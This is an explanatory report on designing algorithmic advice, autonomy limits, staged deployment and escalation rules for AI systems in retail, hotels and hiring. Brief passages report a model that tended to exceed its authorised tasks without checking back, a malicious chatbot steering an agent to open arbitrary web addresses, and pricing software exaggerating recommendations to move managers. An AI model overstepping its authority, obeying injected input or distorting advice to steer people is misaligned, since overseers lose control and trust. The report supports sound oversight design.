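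### Advice judged by the decisions it changes

A recommendation to hire someone is useful only if the manager would otherwise have rejected a good applicant. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) build their method on this point in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. Their system can recommend hiring, recommend rejection or give no advice. They assume that a recommendation never pushes a manager in the opposite direction, so she either complies or does what she would have done without it. The best advice depends on which applicants she would misjudge and whether she would comply in those cases.

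An online experiment tested the idea with 1,083 people, who each decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. The participants knew the role an applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type. All applicants for engineering roles were good, compared with 60 per cent for sales and 40 per cent for communications. Someone making perfect use of either the role or the personality type alone would have been right 76 per cent of the time.

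Without advice, participants made the right choice in 69.5 per cent of cases. With advice from an algorithm designed to make the best predictions by itself, they were right in 76.2 per cent. A "complementary" algorithm left decisions about engineers to the participants and was designed for the other two roles. With its advice, participants were right in 81.6 per cent of cases, better than either people or the algorithm could do alone.

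The two algorithms gave different advice on only one of the five personality types. Most applicants of that type were good, so the predictive algorithm recommended hiring them, but most of those applying for sales or communications were bad. The complementary algorithm therefore recommended rejecting everyone of that type and relied on participants to override it for engineers. Participants departed from its advice in 25.6 per cent of cases, compared with 19.7 per cent for the predictive algorithm. The complementary algorithm's advice led to better decisions even though participants followed it less often, which is another reason not to use adherence as a measure of quality.

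This worked because the experiment showed participants the rule behind the advice. Someone who thought "reject" was a judgment of the applicant would have turned away good engineers. According to a short test, 376 of the 961 participants who received recommendations misunderstood something about their algorithm. The benefits were larger among those who answered every question correctly, and mostly not statistically significant among the rest.

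The participants were not practising managers, and they could see exactly how role and personality determined ability. A real employer rarely knows what its managers know. For that situation, McLaughlin and Spiess propose a cautious rule that gives advice only where managers deciding alone are wrong so often that the opposite choice would do better on average. If a wrong rejection and a wrong hire are equally harmful, the system would recommend hiring a type of applicant only if more than half of those whom managers rejected would have done well. To apply the rule, the employer needs to know how rejected applicants would have performed, and those outcomes are missing.

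### Exaggerated price changes in hotels

The clearest evidence that commercial advice may be designed to influence managers comes from hotels. In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (*Management Science*, January 2026), Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner examined nine European hotels that were clients of a company that recommends room prices. The data covered about 14 months, with almost six million daily observations of recommended and actual prices and about 60,000 bookings. Most of the hotels were family-run, with about 50 rooms, and their managers spent little of the week on pricing.

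The managers changed the price of a given room and arrival date about once a month, while the recommendation changed about four times as often. They could accept a set of recommendations with one click, but setting a different price meant opening another screen and typing it in. In the main sample, managers copied the recommendation exactly in 84 per cent of price changes, and in 95 per cent when the recommendation had moved by at least 10 per cent. When managers set their own price, a recommended change of 1 per cent went with an actual change of about 0.72 per cent.

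Garcia and colleagues explain this pattern by the time it takes a manager to change a price. The manager and the company that designs the software both want higher profits, but the software can change a price without taking anyone's time, while the manager has to stop other work. The company therefore has a reason to exaggerate the recommendation, because a larger gap between the current and recommended prices makes a change seem more worthwhile. If a room costs 100 euros and the software's best estimate of the right price is 110, it might recommend 112. A manager who accepts will then charge 2 euros too much.

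Recommended changes are, on average, an estimated 1.2 times as large as the software's information justifies, with estimates for individual hotels ranging from about 1.1 to 1.7. The figure of 0.72 alone would suggest an exaggeration of 1.39, but managers tend to set prices by hand when their own information contradicts the advice, which accounts for part of the gap.

The researchers had no access to the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from a model of how the company and the managers behave. The model assumes that managers expect the exaggeration and correct for it when they set prices themselves. Managers who simply gave the advice too little weight, like the store manager who averages, could also produce a figure below 1, so the exaggeration is plausible but unconfirmed.

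Garcia and colleagues then compared the losses from wrong prices under different arrangements, using a hotel that never changes its prices as the baseline. Managers with recommendations avoided only 1 to 3 per cent of the baseline loss. Software that set the prices itself, without exaggerating, would have avoided 4 to 36 per cent, depending on the hotel. About 80 per cent of the gain came from more frequent price changes and only 10 per cent from removing the exaggeration. The remaining 10 per cent came from processing information without effort.

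These results count more against the approval process than against the managers' knowledge. In the pooled estimates, managers could in principle learn roughly two thirds of what determines the best price, but they rarely had time to. Delegation would discard that knowledge, and at three hotels more than 90 per cent of the loss would remain. The simulation covers only nine small hotels, and managers with more time for pricing might do considerably better.

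The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* suggests that such exaggeration is likely wherever people can easily leave things as they are. That claim goes beyond the evidence from one pricing company, but the incentive to exaggerate does exist elsewhere, for instance if a software supplier advertises its clients' results or earns more when managers act on its advice.

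### Showing the untailored estimate

To use private information well, a manager needs to know what the system actually estimates. In the yoghurt example, the system recommends 70 pots so that the manager will order 60. If a colleague covers her shift and accepts the recommendation, the store orders 10 too many. If she knows that a street festival will raise demand by 40 pots and adds 40 to the recommendation, she orders 110 instead of 100. Once she notices that the recommendations are too high, she may move only a third of the way from her own figure towards them. The system would then have to recommend 80 to get her to order 60.

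Exaggerated recommendations also make the record misleading. If the log contains only the exaggerated 70, an auditor who sees sales of 60 will think the system forecasts badly. If the system learns from accepted orders, it may learn the exaggerated figure as the correct one.

There is still a good case for taking overrides into account. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, advice chosen for the correct θ never does worse on average than the manager's usual practice, while the plan that would be best if always followed can. The system can tailor its advice in this way without hiding anything from the manager. It can tell her that the large meat order is worth 100 euros with a price cut on Thursday and nothing without it, and ask whether she will make the cut. Her answer is probably more accurate than any estimate of θ. If she commits to the cut, the large order may be good advice even in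 a store where overall adherence is 50 per cent.

Exaggerating a number is harder to defend. If hotel managers expect it, as the model assumes, exaggeration only makes the price they copy less accurate, without leading them to overestimate how far the best price has moved. Yet the company cannot just stop, because managers who expect exaggeration would also discount an honest figure. Showing the unexaggerated estimate in a form the hotel can verify would help both sides. The software could still draw attention to urgent changes by listing rooms in order of the expected loss from leaving their prices unchanged, which would address the managers' lack of time without distorting the recommended price.

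A manager who sees a tailored recommendation beside the plain estimate has two figures to read and may not understand why they differ. In the hiring experiment, people did slightly better with the complementary algorithm than with a more complex version that should in theory have beaten it, although the difference was not statistically significant. None of these studies tested showing the two figures side by side. The retailer could test this by showing both for a random half of its products and comparing waste and empty shelves with the other half.

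Logging both the plain estimate and the advice shown takes none of the manager's time, so there is little reason not to do it. For each recommendation, the log should also hold the manager's assumed response and the reason for any difference between the two figures. A company that buys its software from a supplier should require all four fields in the contract. Otherwise it can only infer from its managers' behaviour whether the advice was exaggerated, as the hotel study did.

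## Limits on what the system may do without approval

At the hotels, most of the estimated gain from letting software set prices came from changing them more often than busy managers could. Setting autonomy limits lets an organisation get part of that gain without giving the software full control. The software can act within these limits without approval, but any action outside them is either blocked or held until a person approves it.

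Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes guidance for businesses on limiting what AI agents may do without approval. The first version was launched on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The current text, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how far it may decide for itself how to reach a goal). A system that can only order yoghurt has a small action-space but a lot of autonomy if nobody checks how much it orders. The guidance includes case studies supplied by the companies themselves, which illustrate how firms set limits. They are weak evidence that the limits work because they give almost no error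 rates.

### Type and size of a single action

The simplest limit is a list of the types of action the system may take alone. Dayos, a company that sells automation software, scored each type of internal IT request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without approval. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It takes no action on the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

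A list of permitted action types keeps the system from making decisions nobody meant to delegate, but a permitted action can have the same effect as a forbidden one. Suppose the retailer lets its system correct product data, and the system changes the case size of a juice from twelve bottles to one. The next order for 48 bottles goes to the supplier as 48 cases, or 576 bottles. In recruitment, the software company X0PA requires a person to approve shortlists and final selections. But if an agent ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 30, the agent has in effect rejected the other 370.

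A limit on the size of a single action catches gross errors if it uses the right measure. A ceiling of twice the product's usual order would block the order when the faulty feed turns 45 pots of yoghurt into 450, but a ceiling of 500 euros per order would not, because 450 pots at 50 cents each cost only 225 euros. The first ceiling alone would let the system double an order for champagne at a cost of thousands of euros, so the retailer needs both. The retailer should also apply both to each product's daily total, because several small orders could otherwise exceed the limits together.

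### Totals over a period

Even a strict limit on single orders does not control the sum. Suppose the retailer's 10,000 weekly orders cost 200 euros each on average, or 2 million euros in all, and the system may raise any order by up to 10 per cent without approval. If it raises them all, the extra cost is:

10,000 × 200 × 0.10 = 200,000 euros a week

No order has broken its limit. If the rule compares each order with the previous week's, the increases also compound, and after eight weeks purchases could reach:

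2,000,000 × 1.1⁸ ≈ 4.3 million euros a week

The comparison therefore needs a fixed reference, such as the quantities head office last approved. The retailer also needs a limit on the total weekly increase in purchases. If the limit is 3 per cent, or 60,000 euros, the system can raise 3,000 average orders by 20 euros each before it needs approval.

If the whole company shares a single allowance, stores that order on Monday could use it up before the others order on Thursday. Dividing the allowance avoids this and gives each store 1,500 euros. Changes that cancel out can still go unnoticed. If the system orders 150,000 euros more of spirits and 150,000 euros less of fresh fruit, total purchases stay at 2 million euros. A second total that counts increases and decreases alike would show 300,000 euros of changes.

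Terminal 3, a data company, limits the total its payroll agent can pay. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum for the combined bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. This protects the company from a large overpayment, but the agent could still pay one employee 500 euros too much and another 500 too little.

The retailer also has to decide what the system does when it reaches a limit and nobody is available to approve more. IMDA suggests refusing the action by default in such cases. That is sensible for payments, but refusing a yoghurt order leaves an empty shelf. For routine goods, a better default is to order the last quantity that a person approved.

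### Reversibility and delay

A retailer can give the system more freedom where mistakes are easy to undo. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It also warns that an action becomes harder to reverse once it creates obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

A delay before an action takes effect can give staff time to reverse it. If the system sends orders at 6 p.m. and the supplier starts loading at 10 p.m., staff have four hours to cancel, or two if everyone who could cancel goes home at 8 p.m. The delay helps only if someone checks the orders or an alert flags the unusual ones.

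Whether an action is reversible depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible and has a reviewer audit a sample of automated requests every two weeks. An engineer can revoke access that the agent granted by mistake, but can't take back files that someone copied in the meantime. A store can correct a price in seconds, but can't undo sales already made at the wrong price.

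### Data and tools

Some of the strongest limits restrict which data and tools the system can access. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving the system only the access its task requires. For example, Terminal 3's payroll agent never receives salaries or bank details. It works with reference codes, while a separate protected environment does the calculations.

Tests by Google and three Singapore government bodies show why such limits are safer than relying on an agent's discretion. In one test, an agent helping citizens apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application did not need, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required. In another, a malicious chatbot sometimes got the agent to open arbitrary web addresses.

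Restricting a system's data can make its recommendations worse. For example, a system that cannot read the calendar of local events cannot account for a street festival. Restrictions also fail when permissions that look harmless alone are dangerous together. A system that can both read supplier emails and change bank details could act on a fraudulent email requesting payment to a new account.

### How far the system may change itself

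An adaptive system needs one more limit, on how far its recommendations may move before a person reviews them. The retailer can keep a fixed set of test cases, run them every week, and compare the results with those of the last approved version:

change = Σ |new order − approved order| ÷ Σ approved orders

Suppose the approved version recommends 45, 48 and 30 units in three cases, and the current system recommends 50, 44 and 33. The absolute differences, which keep increases and cuts from cancelling out, are 5, 4 and 3 units. They total 12, so the change is about 10 per cent of the 123 units the approved version recommends.

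A real test set should include holidays, new products and heatwaves, because the limit cannot detect changes in situations that the set leaves out. The limit can also hold back useful learning. If customers really start buying twice as much oat milk, the system should adapt. Reaching the limit should therefore prompt a review rather than an automatic return to old values.

### Why limits belong outside the model

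An organisation could write its limits into a language model's instructions, such as "do not spend more than 60,000 euros extra this week". But the model may misread the instruction or receive an outside email that contradicts it. The model may also lack the information to comply, since an agent that handles one store can't see what the others have spent. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had cancelled the model's planned October launch after tests in which it tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back.

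IMDA therefore prefers fixed rules in the surrounding software, especially for risky actions. At the retailer, every proposed order could pass through a gateway, a small program between the system and the suppliers. The gateway checks the type and size of the order, adds the cost to the running total, and then sends the order, holds it for approval or refuses it. The model cannot override the gateway's rules. Darapaneni and colleagues call this "action control". Ordinary access control determines which data a program may read. Action control also covers what the program may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them, and it applies when the program acts.

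The gateway must check each order against the remaining allowance and deduct its amount in a single step. Otherwise, if 1,000 euros remain and two orders for 800 euros each arrive together, the gateway could check both before deducting either, approve both, and exceed the limit by 600 euros. The gateway must also be the only route to the supplier, because an agent with a browser and a password for the supplier's website can bypass it.

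Fixed rules work best for quantities and permissions, but they cannot judge whether a draft appraisal is unfair to an employee. IMDA accepts that a second model may be the better safeguard when a risk is hard to define. It recommends additional monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

### Delegating prices with and without the right to override

Within these limits, a company can let the system act alone or let a manager change each decision. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, compared the two arrangements in a laboratory experiment with 300 participants. Participants played in pairs as competing sellers, and each chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5 in every round. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller if the price was at most 4, and split equally between the sellers if the prices were the same.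 If both sellers charged 4, each earned 4 × 30 = 120 points. If one charged 3 instead, that seller earned 3 × 60 = 180 points in that round and the other earned nothing.

Each participant played five games of unpredictable length, and opponents changed at random between games. A third always set their own prices. Another third could hand their pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and the rest could have the algorithm recommend prices, which they could override in any round. The algorithm had learned in simulations to keep prices high. It charged 4 as long as the other seller did, dropped to 1 after being undercut, and returned to 4 once both had charged 1. The researchers stopped it from learning during the experiment.

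| Arrangement | Games in which participants used the algorithm | Average market price, first game | Average market price, last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 53% | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations with a right to override | 82% | 2.09 | 2.22 |

The right to override made people more willing to use the algorithm but removed much of its benefit to the sellers. Each seller earned 120 points a round when both delegated fully, compared with about 69 when both received recommendations. Sellers followed the advice to charge 4 between 50 and 79 per cent of the time, depending on the game. When the algorithm recommended 1, they charged more in 32 to 43 per cent of rounds. This prolonged the price war, because the algorithm would not recommend 4 again until both had charged 1. As with the barbecue meat, a plan with several steps can do badly if people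 carry out only some of them.

Full delegation had a different weakness, because some participants who set their own prices repeatedly undercut an opponent's algorithm, even though this earned them less than cooperating. Sellers who had delegated earned about 21 points a round against such opponents and 90 against others. Experiences like this probably discouraged delegation, which became less common from game to game.

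The overrides hurt the sellers, but customers paid less, and the algorithm's advantage came from avoiding competition. The experiment did not test a middle course, such as letting the algorithm choose freely between 2 and 3. If a company limits only the size of each price change, two algorithms can still reach high prices in small steps. A ceiling on the margin over cost would address this more directly.

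### From shadow mode to full use

Users often loosen limits as they become familiar with a system. According to the technology site The Decoder, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving any actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. After around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. They also interrupted it more often, with the rate rising from about 5 to 9 per cent, so experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to intervening when needed.

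Growing trust is only one possible reason. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text, points out that the program asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may have changed the setting to suit their preferences. People who distrusted the program may also have stopped using it before their 750th session. Ordering mistakes can also be harder to reverse, because a store manager cannot return opened yoghurt the way a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code. Familiarity is therefore a poor reason to give an ordering system more autonomy.

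Under a staged process, evidence rather than familiarity determines what the system may do without approval. The draft protocol by Shahid and colleagues has three stages: shadow, trial and production (full use). The table applies them to the retailer.

| Stage | What happens to orders | Evidence needed to move up | Reasons to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Managers order without seeing the recommendations, which go only into the log | Less waste and fewer empty shelves than with the managers' orders, including in holiday weeks | – |
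| Trial | Managers check every recommendation before an order goes out | Independent checks find few serious errors, and the gateway blocks forbidden test orders | A serious error, or worse results than the managers' own |
| Full use | Orders within the limits go out alone, and staff review a sample | New evidence for each wider limit | A serious error, faulty data, limits reached repeatedly, or a major update |

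In shadow mode, if a product did not sell out, the retailer can calculate how the system's order would have turned out. It should not leave out the products that did sell out, because a larger order of those would have been profitable. The generously stocked random set of products described earlier solves this problem.

Shahid and colleagues give a sample rule for promoting a system. It requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents or policy violations, low rates of overrides and rejections, a normal rate of abstentions, and approval by the people responsible. They leave the thresholds to each organisation and have not tested the rule. The override rate is its weak point, because IMDA treats a low rate as a possible sign that people approve without checking. A bad system could therefore qualify for promotion because its reviewers were careless.

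A system with a clean record may also still make serious errors. If it makes n independent decisions without one, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 3 ÷ n (at 95 per cent confidence). After 300 clean orders, the rate could still be 1 per cent, or 100 serious errors among the retailer's 10,000 weekly orders. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the retailer would need 30,000 clean orders, or three weeks' worth. In practice it would need more, because orders in the same week share weather and data feeds and so are not independent.

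An organisation can introduce a system in stages. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It prepared central logging and further controls before extending access to other agencies. The retailer could start with tinned food in five stores, then add fresh food and price cuts separately, when there is evidence to support each one.

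Any duty manager should be able to return the system to trial at once, while promotion needs a review. The draft protocol also lets an authorised person set a mode ceiling, which prevents the system from going above a chosen stage. But a return to trial means each store manager must again spend over four hours a week checking orders, and IMDA warns that people who rely on agents can lose the skills to work without them. The retailer can reduce this checking by moving only the failed part back to trial. If dairy products make up 25 of a store's 250 orders, checking them takes 25 minutes.

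### Approving updates and changing the limits

Promotion applies to a particular version, so the system should have to qualify again after a major update. IMDA recommends a light review for minor changes, such as refined instructions, and a full review for model updates or changes in autonomy.

Reviewers can begin by running the old and new versions on the same past orders, which neither version used in training. Suppose the new version cuts the estimated cost of waste and shortages on 2,000 such orders from 20,000 to 18,500 euros, but raises it for fish from 1,000 to 2,200. The total improves despite a serious fault in the fish orders, so the retailer could release the update for everything except fish. If both versions give the same recommendation for 1,700 of the orders, reviewers need to read only the other 300. As explained earlier, the test set should include some orders that the old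 version did not influence.

A staged release limits the damage from faults that the test misses. If an update costs each store 100 euros a day, a week's trial in two stores costs 1,400 euros, compared with 28,000 across all 40. Two stores are enough to reveal a large fault but far too few to detect a 1 per cent loss in sales. For promotions and hiring, a short trial can show whether recommendations change sharply but not whether they improve.

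To return to the old version (a rollback), the retailer needs a saved copy of the model, its settings and the programs that prepare its data. The retailer should rehearse the rollback before an emergency. A rollback does not undo past deliveries, so the old version has to start from the current stock. Shahid and colleagues record the rollback as a new entry in the log.

Some systems update continuously, so nobody can approve every small change. The retailer could let the forecast follow daily sales, within the limit on how much the system may change itself, but keep the ordering formula, the size of the reserve and the value placed on waste unchanged until the next review.

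The system must not be able to alter its own limits. IMDA makes an organisation's leaders responsible for defining permitted uses and access to data, and advises that users should not give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves. At the retailer, one person could tighten a limit immediately, but loosening it would take two people, at least one of them without a sales-based bonus. A temporary increase should end automatically. If head office raises the weekly purchasing limit from 2.06 to 2.6 million euros for Christmas, the limit should return to 2.06 million on 1 January. A company that buys its software also needs a contract that prohibits the supplier from updating the model or resetting the limits without the company's approval.

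## Deciding which cases go to a person

An autonomy limit treats all actions of the same type and size alike, although the system's confidence may be very high for one order and very low for the next. Escalation instead sends individual cases from the system to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. If the retailer escalates too few cases, avoidable errors get through, but if it escalates too many, its managers go back to clicking through long lists.

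### The escalation rule

The basic rule compares the expected cost of letting the system act alone with the expected cost of a review. Let p be the system's chance of being right, q the reviewer's, L the loss from an error and c the cost of the review:

- system alone: (1 − p) × L
- review: c + (1 − q) × L

The system should act alone if the first cost is no higher than the second, which means:

p ≥ q − c ÷ L

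Suppose the retailer's system proposes a new price for a product in all 40 stores. A wrong price costs 500 euros. A pricing specialist is right 98 per cent of the time, and half an hour of her work costs 15 euros:

0.98 − 15 ÷ 500 = 0.95

If the system has a 90 per cent chance of being right, letting it act alone costs 50 euros on average, while a review costs 15 + 10 = 25 euros, so the case should go to the specialist. For a Christmas promotion where an error would cost 5,000 euros, the threshold rises to 0.977. The threshold cannot exceed q, the reviewer's accuracy, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the system adds both cost and errors.

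The threshold drops quickly for small decisions. If a wrong juice order costs 25 euros and a six-minute check costs 3 euros, the threshold is 0.86. If an error costs less than about 3 euros, checking is not worthwhile.

Suppose the specialist has so many cases that her accuracy falls to 90 per cent. The threshold for an ordinary price then falls from 0.95 to 0.87, so the system should keep more cases even though its prices are no more reliable than before, because the rule compares only the available options. When the system's price has a 90 per cent chance of being right, acting alone costs 50 euros, a review by the overloaded specialist costs 15 + 50 = 65 euros, and a review by a rested specialist would cost 25. The retailer therefore loses 25 euros on each such case by having too few reviewers, and it should weigh that loss against the cost of hiring another.

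### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow gave such a machine a reject option, which let it leave an unclear character unclassified. If a rejection does a fixed fraction t of the harm an error does, the machine should classify a character only when its best guess has a probability of at least 1 − t.

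*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language-model agents, 1 − c ÷ L, by assuming that the person is always right. In the pricing example this gives 0.97 instead of 0.95. An organisation that assumes its reviewers are always right therefore sends them some cases that are not worth their time.

The reject option sends cases to a person based only on the machine's uncertainty. In learning to defer, which researchers have developed since 2018, the decision is also based on how well the person would do on the same case. Suppose the system has an 85 per cent chance of pricing an ice cream correctly and the same chance for a phone cable, and each wrong price costs 500 euros. The specialist follows the weather and is right about ice cream 98 per cent of the time, but she is right about cables only 80 per cent of the time. Having her review the ice cream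 price reduces the expected loss by 65 euros, while having her review the cable price increases it by 25 euros.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the founding studies trained the predictive model and the deferral rule together. Later methods leave the model fixed and learn only when to defer a case to a person, which suits a company that buys software it cannot retrain.

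### When the inputs to the rule are wrong

The rule needs a value of p for every case, and often the only one available is the system's own confidence. This works if the system is calibrated, meaning that when it reports 95 per cent confidence, it is right in about 95 of every 100 cases. If its confidence is five points too high, a price to which it assigns a 0.95 probability of being right has a true probability of 0.90, and the retailer skips a review that would have saved 25 euros.

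DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions and behaviour, including loan approvals and whether guests cancelled hotel bookings. Each model made a prediction and then chose to act on it or escalate. Most were overconfident. The models' implied estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76 to 97 per cent, while their actual accuracy averaged 75 to 80 per cent. GPT-5-mini looked calibrated overall, with an estimate of 80 per cent and an accuracy of 78, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on content moderation. A retailer should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of decision, such as fresh food, tinned food and prices.

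The models also differed in how accurate a prediction had to be before they acted on it. When the researchers gave the likely accuracy, GPT-5-mini began to act more often than escalate at about 53 per cent, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at about 91 per cent. Training one model to compare the costs explicitly made its choices almost perfect when the prompt stated the accuracy, but only about 84 per cent were right when it did not. The training taught the model to apply the formula, which ordinary software can do more reliably, but did not teach it to estimate the accuracy dependably. The study did not include the strongest models of 2026, so its figures may not apply to them.

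Another way to measure confidence is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Saketos and colleagues generated 20 answers to each question with two models from the Qwen family. On medical examination questions, answers that came up all 20 times were right only 79 per cent of the time for the larger model and 68 per cent for the smaller. On mathematics problems, agreement was a much better sign that an answer was right.

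An organisation can also set the threshold from expert checks instead of trusting the stated confidence. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a process in which one AI program produces an answer, a second scores it, and the first tries again if the score is too low. The organisation chooses a tolerable error rate, such as 5 per cent. Experts then judge a sample of the answers that each possible threshold would release. A threshold passes if the number of errors they find would be improbably low at a true error rate of 5 per cent. If they find at most one error in 100 answers, that probability is:

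0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 3.7 per cent

If the organisation accepts a 5 per cent risk of approving a bad threshold, 3.7 per cent is enough evidence when it tests only one threshold. If it tests ten, it has ten chances to approve a bad one by luck, so the test has to be up to ten times as strict, and 3.7 per cent may no longer be enough. From the thresholds that pass, the method selects the one expected to release the most answers.

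Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports. As expert checks accumulated, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.50 to 24.17 per cent, and about 1.20 per cent of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released answers after consistently high scores, either exceeded the 5 per cent tolerance or released at most 1.30 per cent of the answers. With the better method, experts still had to handle about three quarters of the questions. The guarantee holds only if the system does not change, so an adaptive recommender would need new checks after each significant update.

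The reviewer's accuracy, q, is just as easy to misjudge. The retailer can measure it with cases whose right answer is known, but the average across all cases may mislead, because cases that are difficult for the system are often difficult for people too. Suppose the specialist is right in 98 per cent of all cases but only 84 per cent of those in which the system has low confidence. If the system has an 82 per cent chance of being right in one of these cases, her review reduces the expected loss by 10 euros, which is less than the 15 euros it costs.

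*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why review can stop helping. If people overlook how much of their information the AI already has, a sufficiently capable AI does better without their help. When the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI outperforms the person working alone. People would always improve the result if they contributed only information the AI lacked, as when a manager adds a street festival to the forecast and changes nothing else.

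L is also difficult to estimate, partly because an order is rarely just right or wrong. Ordering 48 pots instead of 45 costs almost nothing, but ordering 450 means throwing most of them away. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) handles this by comparing the loss if the system's output is used without review with the loss that remains after a review, including losses from the reviewer's mistakes. If an order's expected cost in waste and shortages is 12 euros without a review and 7 euros after one, a review is worthwhile if it costs less than 5 euros.

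When a decision is about a person, much of the loss from a mistake falls on that person. An employer that wrongly rejects an applicant may never notice, while the applicant misses out on a job. If the employer counts only its own loss, it will set L too low and review too few rejections.

### Triggers that confidence misses

A confidence figure can be high for reasons unrelated to whether the decision is safe. The retailer therefore needs other triggers that each send a case to a person regardless of p.

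| Trigger | Example at the retailer | Why confidence can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | The first 38-degree day in the data | The model extends the pattern from milder days |
| High stakes | A champagne order for New Year | A small chance of error can still mean a large loss |
| Disagreement between models | One forecasts 60 pots, another 95 | Each model may give its own figure high confidence |
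| Policy rule | A promotion before the required two years in the post | A good forecast of performance does not show that the rules allow it |
| Complaint | A customer was charged more than the advertised price | Nothing in the data looked unusual when the system set the price |

Disagreement is a more useful signal than agreement, because two models trained on the same sales history can make the same mistake.

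IMDA recommends that a person approve high-stakes actions, such as irreversible ones and payments above a set amount. A fixed amount is cruder than the escalation rule but requires no estimate of p. Shahid and colleagues give a sample policy that considers both stakes and confidence. It requires a full review of every highly critical case and every case with confidence below 0.70, a spot check of cases up to 0.85, and at most a sample of those above that. They present these numbers only as an illustration, and copying them could be expensive. In the pricing example, the policy would normally release a case at 0.90 without review, even though a review would save 25 euros.

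*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) requires several conditions to hold before a system acts alone, including high enough confidence, low enough risk and sufficient authority for the decision. If authorities conflict, the case goes to a person. For example, a staff handbook might require two years in a post before promotion, while a newer union agreement requires 18 months. If an employee has been in her post for 20 months, a more accurate prediction of her performance would not settle which rule applies.

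When a customer complains about an error, the business should correct it and search for other cases of the same error. In a hypothetical case from Shahid and colleagues, a customer disputes a charge because a support program quoted the wrong refund policy. The business owner searches the log and finds seven other tickets with the same mistake from the same version of the program. Similarly, if a retailer corrected only the price that one customer noticed, other customers could keep paying too much.

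### From a warning to an intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a repeated sequence of four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Its hiring example shows how a trigger for human review other than confidence might work. An employer uses software to score recorded video interviews. One part transcribes the applicant's answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates their fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English.

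In the monitoring step, the hiring manager receives warnings about poor sound and a high rate of transcription errors. She assesses whether these faults make the applicant's score unreliable and decides whether to use it. If she decides not to, she intervenes by ignoring the score and assessing the applicant herself. She could not detect these faults from the score alone, because the software can calculate a precise percentage even from a garbled transcript.

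Gaube and colleagues separate this real-time layer from two others. Technicians in the systemic layer watch for shifts in scores between groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is unfair to a group. Either can stop the software. This division could also save the retailer work. If 30 stores escalate their yoghurt orders on the same morning, the likely cause is a faulty data feed, and one technician should look into it before 30 managers each spend six minutes reviewing the affected orders.

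The deciding step is the least developed part of the example. Overseers are to rely on their training, duties and discretion, and the hiring manager has no threshold for how many transcription errors make a score unusable. The employer could find one by having recruiters rate a sample of interviews without seeing the scores. If their ratings begin to diverge from the scores once more than, say, 15 per cent of words are wrong, that would be a sensible threshold.

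Gaube and colleagues tried their framework as a documentation template in hiring and three other fields. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem for the other to handle. The researchers do not report whether using the template reduces harm.

### Who receives the case, and by when

A case should go to someone who has the relevant information and the authority to act on it. The store manager can check whether a delivery arrived, but head office should set a price that applies in all 40 stores. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how to learn who is good at which cases while keeping each participant within a long-run workload limit. Without that limit, the best reviewer might get every case, leaving newer colleagues no chance to improve.

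The reviewer also needs enough evidence to form a judgement. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* requires an organisation to specify what this evidence includes, what competence reviewers need and which actions they may take (confirm, correct, abstain or escalate further). For the order on the 38-degree day, the store manager should receive the reason for the escalation, the stock, the sales on the hottest days so far and the deadline. If she sees only "please review" and a quantity, she will probably approve the order.

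Some cases need only one fact from a person. In the protocol drafted by Shahid and colleagues, an agent can pause to ask a question with fixed answers, a deadline and a default. In one of their examples, a staff information program asks the human resources team whether parental leave for adoption follows the same rules as for a birth. The default is to treat each case individually. A team member answers "yes" in 30 seconds, and the program saves the answer as policy for future questions. This is efficient, but it turns a quick reply to one question into a general rule, so a second person should approve the rule before the program applies it to anyone else.

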